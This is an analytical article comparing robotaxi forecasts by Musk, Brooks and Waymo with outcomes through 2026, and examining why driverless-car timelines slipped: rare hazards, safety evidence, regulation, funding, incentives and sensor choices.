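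Three forecasts came true on time, and each looked less than two years ahead. Fortune (2024) reported that Goldstein, an analyst, expected a Tesla service "on a small scale" but doubted it would be extensive. Musk's forecast that the service would operate in several cities came true when Tesla added Dallas and Houston in April 2026. But according to Fortune, Musk also said the business would "move the financial needle a significant way" by the second half of 2026. In October 2026, 苏 judged that Tesla's newer businesses had not yet grown enough to change its finances.

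The successful forecasts were short-term and also modest, describing a small service or a few more cities. In July 2025 Musk was forecasting only five months ahead, but he predicted service for half the population, which did not happen.

### Musk's forecasts year by year

Musk has given dates for self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2013. The next table groups some of these forecasts by target year.

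| Due | What Musk had forecast | What Tesla had at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Cars able to drive 90% of miles themselves (September 2013) | Steering and speed control, mainly for highways, with the driver watching |
| 2017 | Complete autonomy (December 2015); a drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls (October 2016) | Supervised driver assistance; no such drive |
| 2018 | Full autonomy (October 2015); the coast-to-coast drive within six months (February 2018) | Supervised driver assistance; still no such drive |
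| 2019 | A car that collects its owner in a car park and drives to any destination without intervention (February 2019) | Supervised driver assistance |
| 2020 | Over a million robotaxis (April 2019); the basic functions of Level 5 (July 2020) | No robotaxis; a supervised test version of Full Self-Driving for a small group of owners |
| 2021 | A car more reliable than a human driver (January 2021) | The supervised test version, for owners with high safety scores |
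| 2022 | Self-driving in wide release in the US (August 2022) | The test version available to every North American buyer, still supervised |
| 2023 | Full autonomy (May 2023) | Supervised driving |
| 2024 | Mass production of a robotaxi (an aim stated in April 2022) | A prototype, shown in October |
| 2025 | Robotaxis for half the population; no safety drivers (July and September 2025) | A small Austin service with monitors, and a Bay Area service with drivers |
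| 2026 | Millions of fully autonomous Teslas (April 2025); service in dozens of major cities (January 2026) | Driverless service in eight metropolitan areas; customers' cars still supervised |

In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy by the end of 2017, about two years away. In May 2023 he expected it by the end of that year, about seven months away. His forecast date had moved back six years in about seven and a half, so the predicted wait had shrunk by only about a fifth of the time that had passed.

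One of Musk's longest-range forecasts was more accurate. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 a person could get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at the destination. Tesla's robotaxi passengers have been able to do that in parts of Austin since January 2026, about two years late. A year after making that forecast, Musk was promising full autonomy within three years.

Tesla's more recent delays have been much shorter. According to Brooks, Musk wanted to add cities including Dallas, Houston, Miami, Phoenix and Las Vegas by the end of 2025. Driverless service reached Dallas and Houston less than four months late and Miami about six months late. Phoenix and Las Vegas still had no driverless service in December 2026. Musk has also met some narrow targets, such as starting Cybercab production in April 2026, although production was very slow at first.

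His broadest forecasts were still far from being met. Texas had authorised 1,958 Tesla robotaxis by 4 December 2026, including cars not yet carrying passengers, and the "millions" he forecast would be at least a thousand times as many.

Musk has often hedged his forecasts by calling some dates guesses, admitting to being optimistic and making many forecasts depend on regulators. But in February 2019 he said he was certain that a Tesla would drive without intervention that year, adding "That is not a question mark". Regulatory delays cannot explain the missed dates in Texas, which for years required no state permit for driverless cars.

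Investors sued Tesla in 2023, alleging that Musk's statements about self-driving had misled them. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. The ruling may be a reasonable reading of securities law, but it is not a good reason to rely on the dates Musk gave.

Tesla's customers have planned around these forecasts. In April 2019 Musk presented the robotaxi network as a way for owners to earn money from their cars. In July 2025 he said they could join it the following year (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). By September 2026 Tesla was seeking buyers for fleets of Cybercabs, but people who had bought Full Self-Driving still could not earn fares with their own cars (Dow, 2026, *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*). Tesla now aims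 to add the first customer-owned Model Ys in the second quarter of 2027, but has not explained how earnings or insurance will work (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*).

Some Tesla owners may have to wait longer for full self-driving. Tesla said in October 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for it, but the company's third-generation computer cannot run the unsupervised software. Ten years later, shareholders asked when owners of cars with that computer would learn whether they would get a free upgrade. The question ranked fifth by shareholder votes, but Lambert found that Tesla skipped it on the October 2026 earnings call and answered others that had fewer votes.

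Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said in October that the company is trying to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of December 2026, according to Hogan in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Musk added that Tesla would keep most of the cars.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than", meaning that the event would not happen before the year given. His main predictions about driverless taxis and roads were:

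| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in November 2026 |
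| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |

Brooks's forecast of when driverless cars would reach ten cities was very good. He said it would take at least seven years, and it took a little more than eight. Many executives in 2017 expected driverless cars in large numbers by about 2020.

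Brooks's 2032 prediction was wrong by about eight years. He acknowledged in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, but he does not consider the prediction simply wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo sometimes drops passengers away from the address they asked for.

The second objection is fair, because the prediction was about arbitrary stops. The first is weaker, because the 2018 prediction did not mention remote assistance, and adding that condition after the service appeared makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Brooks says he is holding companies to what they promised at the time. That is a reasonable way to judge the companies, but it is lenient when he uses it to score his own forecast.

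A "no earlier than" forecast is also easy to get right, because it holds even if the event never happens, as with the reserved freeway lane. It is impressive only when other people expect the event much sooner, as they did in 2018. Brooks took more risk when he also set a latest date. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of failing.

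In mid-2026, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction safe 18 months early. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15, more than he expected, but it would still have to more than triple its cities within a year to prove him wrong.

He has been less reliable about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. Tesla began driverless rides in Austin three weeks later, and the Cybercab carried paying passengers there in September. Tesla's service is still much smaller than Waymo's, but his forecast about the Cybercab was too pessimistic.

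Other sceptics also claimed too soon that they had been proved right. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), a column about Brooks's predictions, described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Authorities had ordered Cruise's robotaxis off the streets, but Waymo's were still operating. In September 2026, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

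### Waymo's targets for 2026

Waymo has a better record on opening cities than on the size of its service:

| Measure | Target for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| US cities | 10 | 15 in November |
| Vehicles | 8,000 | About 4,000 in October |
| Paid rides a week | 1 million | More than 500,000 in October |

The city target comes from the five expansions that Brooks listed in January. Waymo had also announced other cities, including Denver and San Diego, so it beat his total by more than it beat its own plans. Waymo itself announced the ride target in late 2025, but the vehicle target is less official. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* attributes it to a Semafor report based on people familiar with the plans.

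Waymo had until 31 December to meet the vehicle and ride targets, but it would have had to double both figures in little more than two months. Its 4,000 cars were providing about 500,000 rides a week, which is about 125 per car, or 18 a day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars, so missing the vehicle target would probably mean missing the ride target too.

Counting cities overstates the expansion. Hubbard puts Waymo's California rides at about 357,000 a week in September, roughly 70% of its national total in October. Most of the new cities have small fleets, but each counts as much as San Francisco in the list of 15.

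An opening can also have more than one date, and a forecaster could make a company look late by choosing the later one. Waymo began carrying people from its waiting list in Dallas in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). February is the fairer date, because Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 riders there by August.

Waymo's reported goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 is the same number it announced with Jaguar in 2018, but about five years later than first planned. Under the 2018 plan, each car would make about 50 trips a day, nearly three times as many as now. At the present rate, 20,000 cars would provide about 360,000 trips a day, not the million planned in 2018.

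### The forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts have a worse record than forecasts as a whole. People remember a promise of a million robotaxis, and some keep lists of Musk's missed dates, but few kept track of analysts who, like Goldstein, correctly expected a small service. The 15 forecasts above have the same bias, because most were included for being well known.

Brooks's collection of executives' forecasts from around 2017 has the same problem. Of its 20 predictions, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. They cannot give a reliable success rate for such forecasts, because Brooks uses them to illustrate the hype and the executives were all forecasting much the same technology. They do show that many executives besides Musk were too optimistic.

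Confident pessimistic forecasts that turn out wrong are also easy to forget. Someone who said in 2018 that no member of the public would ride in a driverless taxi for decades was wrong within three years, but had no missed launch date for reporters to write about.

Repeated surveys reduce the risk of counting only some forecasts, because the organisers ask everyone the same question and keep all the answers. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people in the industry in 2021 and 2023, and their expected dates for automated driving slipped by two or three years on average between the two surveys. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected automated driving to be at least as far away as respondents had in 2021, even though they were answering a questionnaire and not promoting a launch.

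## Why the timelines slipped

Rare hazards, the need to prove safety, regulation and a shortage of money could each have delayed driverless cars. Commercial pressure, by contrast, gives a company a reason to announce an early date regardless of how the engineering is going.

### Rare situations

Suppose a car's software mishandles 10,000 types of hazard, and the car meets each type on average once per 100 million miles. Together they cause one problem every 10,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each type the first time a test car meets it. After m test miles, the chance that a given type has not yet turned up is e^(−m/100,000,000), so on average that share of the original problem rate remains.

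| Test miles | Share of the problem rate removed | Average miles between problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,100 |
| 10 million | 10% | 11,100 |
| 100 million | 63% | 27,200 |
| 500 million | 99% | 1.5 million |

Ten common types of problem, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, would together cause one problem every 10,000 miles. But a million test miles would almost certainly reveal all ten.

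A real car is likely to have both sorts of fault, which makes early progress misleading. With both sets, the car starts with a problem every 5,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, the common faults are gone and the average distance between problems has doubled to about 10,100 miles. The next million miles of testing would add only about 100 miles to that average, though a manager might expect it to double again. The next doubling would take nearly 70 million miles of testing.

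*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives a harsher example, in which 100,000 types of surprise each occur once per 100 billion miles. A billion test miles would reveal only 1% of them. Fixing those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if real roads are like this, a company may never reach acceptable safety just by test driving and fixing the failures it finds.

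Nobody knows how many rare hazards exist on real roads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that variation in both human and automated driving follows a power law, which means extreme behaviour is far more common than a bell curve would predict. Waymo found no match in its scenario library for a quarter of the simulated collisions it reviewed. Both findings suggest that there are many rare hazards.

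Taken literally, the model predicts too much delay. Waymo took about ten years to drive its first 10 million miles, which under the model would have cut the problem rate by only a tenth, yet it had a public driverless service by 2020. It could launch before meeting every hazard on the road because it started in suburbs, where driving is simpler, rehearsed many dangerous situations in simulation, and had cars that could request remote assistance.

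In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman regards remote assistance as the industry's admission that software cannot learn every rare case. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. Some were probably routine confirmations, but a company that had waited to launch until its software never needed help would still be testing.

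Rarity also doesn't explain some of the faults that have held Waymo back very well, because stopped school buses and closed lanes are everyday sights. Koopman counts them as edge cases because he uses the term for anything scarce in the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, almost any software mistake involves an edge case. His definition may help engineers decide what data to collect, but it isn't evidence that rare events caused a delay.

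### One clean ride

On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a small Google prototype with a top speed of 25 mph. In Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), a team member recalls being confident by then that the technology could handle "even the most challenging situations". The car dealt with four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian pushing a stroller. Ten years later, Austin's school district was documenting cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

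Both events could have happened even if the same software improved a great deal in between. One clean ride shows with 95% confidence only that a car fails on fewer than 95% of such rides. Software that failed once in 1,000 rides would almost certainly get through a demonstration, but it would fail 500 times a week at Waymo's current 500,000 rides a week.

Two years after Mahan's ride, Waymo (2017) announced that its fully self-driving vehicles "are here". But Waymo (2020) reported that only 5–10% of its rides in 2020 had been driverless before it opened the service to the public that October. Waymo (2025) reported more than 10 million driverless rides in total by July 2025. The next 10 million took about seven months, according to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026).

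Waymo took five years to get from one demonstration to a public service in one city, and more than ten to reach ten cities. Part of the first five years went into moving from the slow prototype to a full-size minivan that could use faster roads. Most of that time was most likely needed to make the cars reliable. Regulation and money don't explain that period well, because Arizona's rules were permissive and Alphabet could afford the losses. The reliability work would be enough to explain why Sergey Brin's 2012 forecast missed by three years.

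### Waiting for proof

A company can have a safe car without yet knowing it is safe, because measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The time needed to gather that evidence might seem to explain most of the delay.

But Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 without that kind of proof. It drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year, far too few even to test its injury rate. It still expands before it has the statistics. Its published safety comparison covers five metropolitan areas, a third of the number it served in November 2026.

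The need for evidence has slowed Waymo more when it adds new driving conditions. It did not begin carrying the public on freeways until November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix, and Potter notes that it has since had to halt freeway rides twice. The first halt lasted more than two months. Hubbard estimates that California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. If the halt caused the whole summer dip, it reduced Waymo's weekly rides in the state by about 9%, a smaller setback than a delay of years.

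Showing that robotaxis are safe in snow could take longer, because snowy streets are available for testing only in winter. Electrek reported that Waymo sent manually driven test cars to Minneapolis before the winter of 2025. If engineers find a serious fault in the last snow of March, they can test a repair on a track or in simulation, but may have to wait until December to check it on a snowy street. A second such fault the next winter could bring the total delay to two years.

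### Regulation

If regulation had been the main obstacle, driverless services should have appeared first where the rules were loosest. Texas is a good test because a 2017 state law let cars run without a human driver from that September and, according to the Texas House Research Organization, barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. Even before that, no Texas law banned automated vehicles, according to Roads & Bridges' *New law allows driverless vehicles on Texas roads* (2017).

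| State | Rules at the time | Cruise's first paid driverless rides | Waymo's first public driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Company statements | December 2022 | October 2020 |
| Texas | No state permit | December 2022 | 2025 |
| California | Permits from two agencies | June 2022 | November 2022, free; August 2023, paid |

Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco before it entered either of the permissive states (Hope, 2022, *GM's Cruise Robotaxis Expanding to Phoenix, Austin*). *Cruise Launches in Phoenix and Austin* (Hope, 2022) gives the dates of the company's first paid rides in those cities. Waymo, by contrast, began in Arizona, but it did not resume testing in Austin until March 2023 (Waymo, 2023), more than five years after the Texas law took effect.

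The comparison isn't perfect, because both companies' engineers were based near San Francisco, which gave them reason to start there. It still shows that permission alone did not produce a service. Koopman similarly told Congress that existing regulations placed no meaningful limit on companies' ability to develop the technology (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

California's rules caused some delay. According to Cruise (2022), the DMV approved the company's expansion to all of San Francisco at all hours on 15 December 2022. Cruise also needed approval from the Public Utilities Commission, which came nearly eight months later. Given what happened in October 2023, that wait may have been too short.

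By 2026, the difference in launch dates between California and the permissive states could be very small. Waymo opened in San Diego on the same day as in Tampa and Denver, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). California had approved the San Diego service only about two weeks earlier, in mid-August, so the permit may have been the last thing Waymo was waiting for. But Waymo was not ready much sooner in Florida, where it needed no such approval.

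Regulation has become a bigger obstacle as the cars have improved. In November 2025, Understanding AI's *Waymo’s next five cities are all in red states* found that Waymo's next five cities were all in Texas and Florida, and that the company had no clear legal route to a driverless service in Boston, New York, Washington DC or Washington state. The law could keep a capable car off the road indefinitely in those four places. But legal barriers cannot explain why companies missed dates in 2018 or 2020, when none of them could run a large driverless service anywhere.

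The industry has a stronger complaint about vehicle design rules. Exemptions for cars without manual controls come slowly, and the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year makes it hard to recover the cost of a factory. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Zoox opened free rides to the public in San Francisco in November 2025. NHTSA did not allow it to charge fares anywhere until more than eight months later. Zoox's earlier two-year dispute with the agency added to the delay.

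Better rules could have avoided much of this delay without lowering safety, but it affected only vehicles without manual controls. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla all started with ordinary cars with steering wheels, and all three were still late.

### Money

In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, the company building their driverless cars. Argo had about 2,000 employees and was testing in Miami and Austin. It closed 18 months after considering a stock-market listing, according to Fortune (2022). Ford took a $2.7 billion charge and moved its spending to driver assistance.

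Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said the industry had invested more than $100 billion, "yet no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". He also said that cheap, reliable sensors did not exist yet and that neural networks needed breakthroughs before they could drive more safely than people in complex cities (Wessling, 2022, *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown*). Ford's finance chief put mass deployment at least five years away (Stopford, *Ford and VW-backed self-driving startup axed*).

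Argo's closure explains why Ford's 2021 car never arrived, but not why it was late, because Ford had already missed its date when it withdrew the money. Farley's account suggests that slow technical progress drove investors away more than a lack of money slowed the engineers. The same may be true of other companies that quit. Shimanuki and colleagues list Apple, Uber and the truck developer TuSimple among those that left the field or sold their projects, and cite both technical difficulty and cost.

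Waymo survived because its parent, Alphabet, could keep funding it. Alphabet's "Other Bets" segment, which includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025, up from $4.44 billion in 2024, according to Parameter. At an assumed $20 a ride, 500,000 rides a week would bring Waymo about $520 million a year. Few companies could afford losses so much larger than that revenue, but Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, $13 billion of it from Alphabet. It is hard to argue that a shortage of money was holding it back.

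The cost of each ride still limits how fast a service can sensibly grow. Hubbard's figures show that Waymo drove about 8.2 miles in California for every ride in the third quarter of 2026, although the average passenger travelled only 4.25 miles. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing to serve new areas. If demand was too weak, adding cars would not have brought Waymo much closer to a million rides a week.

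Remote assistance seems to be a smaller expense. There were about four assistance stops per 100 rides, so even if each took five minutes of staff time, the average would be 12 seconds a ride. The company also has to pay staff to wait for calls, and keep enough of them for emergencies such as a power cut. It would still need cleaners, chargers and depots even if the software were perfect.

### Incentives

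A chief executive can raise money and support the share price by promising robotaxis soon. Engineers may also prefer to join a company that expects to launch next year, and a cautious date looks worse when a rival has just announced an early one.

In February 2022, as Cruise began offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that this brought Cruise closer to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade. Ford and Lyft had announced their own plan for robotaxis in Miami seven months earlier (Fortune, 2022). At the end of 2022, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that "we are entering the golden years of AV expansion" (Michigan Public, *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year*, 2023), but California suspended Cruise's driverless permits ten months later.

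Waymo has similar incentives. In the month it raised its $16 billion, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo had announced that target before the funding round, so the timing does not show that investors influenced the target.

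None of these statements proves that an executive gave a date they did not believe. Farley came closest to admitting this when he said Ford no longer expected a "sudden aha moment like we used to", but he was admitting to a mistaken belief. Tesla argued in court that Musk's statements were vague optimism, which is more revealing about how seriously the company thought investors should take them.

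People with less to gain were also too optimistic, as McKinsey's surveys showed. Honest error can explain a slip of two or three years, perhaps because early progress with common hazards looked so good. Incentives are a more convincing explanation for the most extreme forecasts, such as a million robotaxis within two years, and for why some executives kept making them after earlier dates had passed.

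Incentives can't explain why a robotaxi took so long to build, except where haste caused a setback. Koopman told Congress that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety. Uber's one-person test crews and Cruise's rapid expansion probably lost those companies more time than they saved.

### Cameras, lidar and maps

Waymo's cars use detailed maps of each city, along with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras and avoids preparing each city in such detail. It also favours end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one large neural network to turn camera images into driving decisions, instead of writing separate software for each step.

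Supporters of Tesla's approach say that extra sensors make cars expensive and that mapping slows expansion. Farley's complaint about sensor costs supports the first point. Waymo's side replies that different sensors fail in different conditions, so a car can still detect its surroundings when low sun blinds a camera.

Waymo's other co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, also disputes Tesla's route to autonomy. In Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026), he argues that driver assistance and full autonomy are different problems, and that a company cannot reach the second by gradually improving the first. Tesla has since weakened that argument by running driverless taxis on a modified version of its customers' software. But it started driverless service more than five years after Waymo, and its crash record is still too short and unclear to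 show that its cars are as safe as Waymo's.

Tesla had driverless service in eight metropolitan areas within 11 months of starting, while Waymo took more than five years to reach that number. Some of Tesla's advantage comes from starting later, with better AI models and chips, and its service areas were often in quieter neighbourhoods. The comparison is encouraging for cameras but doesn't settle the dispute over them.

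The two companies' software has also become more similar. Dolgov says Waymo adapts one large AI model to drive, simulate traffic and judge the driving, then compresses it into smaller models that can run in the car. The companies still disagree, mostly about sensors, maps and how much structure engineers should build around the learned parts.

Learned software may make some faults harder to repair. Koopman notes that extra training sometimes fails to correct unwanted behavior and cites Austin's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning is the reason but says this is speculation.

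The dispute cannot explain why the industry as a whole ran late, because companies on both sides missed their dates. It may explain some of the differences between them, including Tesla's trouble with older cars that cannot run its unsupervised software.

### Faster entry into new cities

Waymo now opens new cities much faster than it did in 2024:

| City | Testing began | Driverless rides without the public | First public riders | Total time |
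|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | March 2023 | By March 2024 | 2025 | About two years |
| Denver | About September 2025 | From July 2026 | September 2026 | About a year |
| San Diego | November 2025 or later | From July 2026 | September 2026 | Under ten months |
| Tampa | November 2025 | From July 2026 | September 2026 | Nine to ten months |

Waymo (2024) had planned to open its Austin service to the public by the end of that year, but the service missed that date. The Denver figure comes from Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026), and the San Diego starting point comes from eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas* (2025).

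The last stage, from the first driverless tests to the first public riders, has shortened most. For at least nine months, only Waymo employees could ride in Austin's driverless cars. In Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, this stage took about three months, and all four cities opened to the public on the same day in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). The three cities that opened in September took less than two months.

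Waymo gives its software much of the credit. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares its cars' driving in each new city with an established baseline and retrains the software for local differences, which are "becoming fewer with every city". Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo also creates rare situations for training with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that builds virtual worlds from text prompts.

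Independent research makes this plausible. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on human driving in Boston and tested in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The software reached its destination in only 42% of the scenes. The researchers then gave it Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and had copies of it practise driving among each other. Its success rate rose to more than 90% without any recordings of Singapore drivers.

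That is a large improvement, but each scene lasted nine seconds, and a taxi that failed in nearly one scene in ten would be useless. The method could spare a company much of the work of collecting driving data in a new city, but the company would still have to show that its car was safe there. Wang and colleagues describe entry into new cities as "costly and slow" even now.

After 2024, Waymo also had more money, more cars and experienced staff, as well as better AI. Its 2026 openings were cautious. It invited riders gradually from a waiting list and, in Denver, used only a few dozen cars, and a company can open sooner if it counts a small service as an opening.

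Cruise had moved even faster without the newest models. In 2022 it went from having no maps, chargers or test cars in Austin to giving driverless rides there in about 90 days, according to The Robot Report. Less than a year later, it stopped driverless service in every city.
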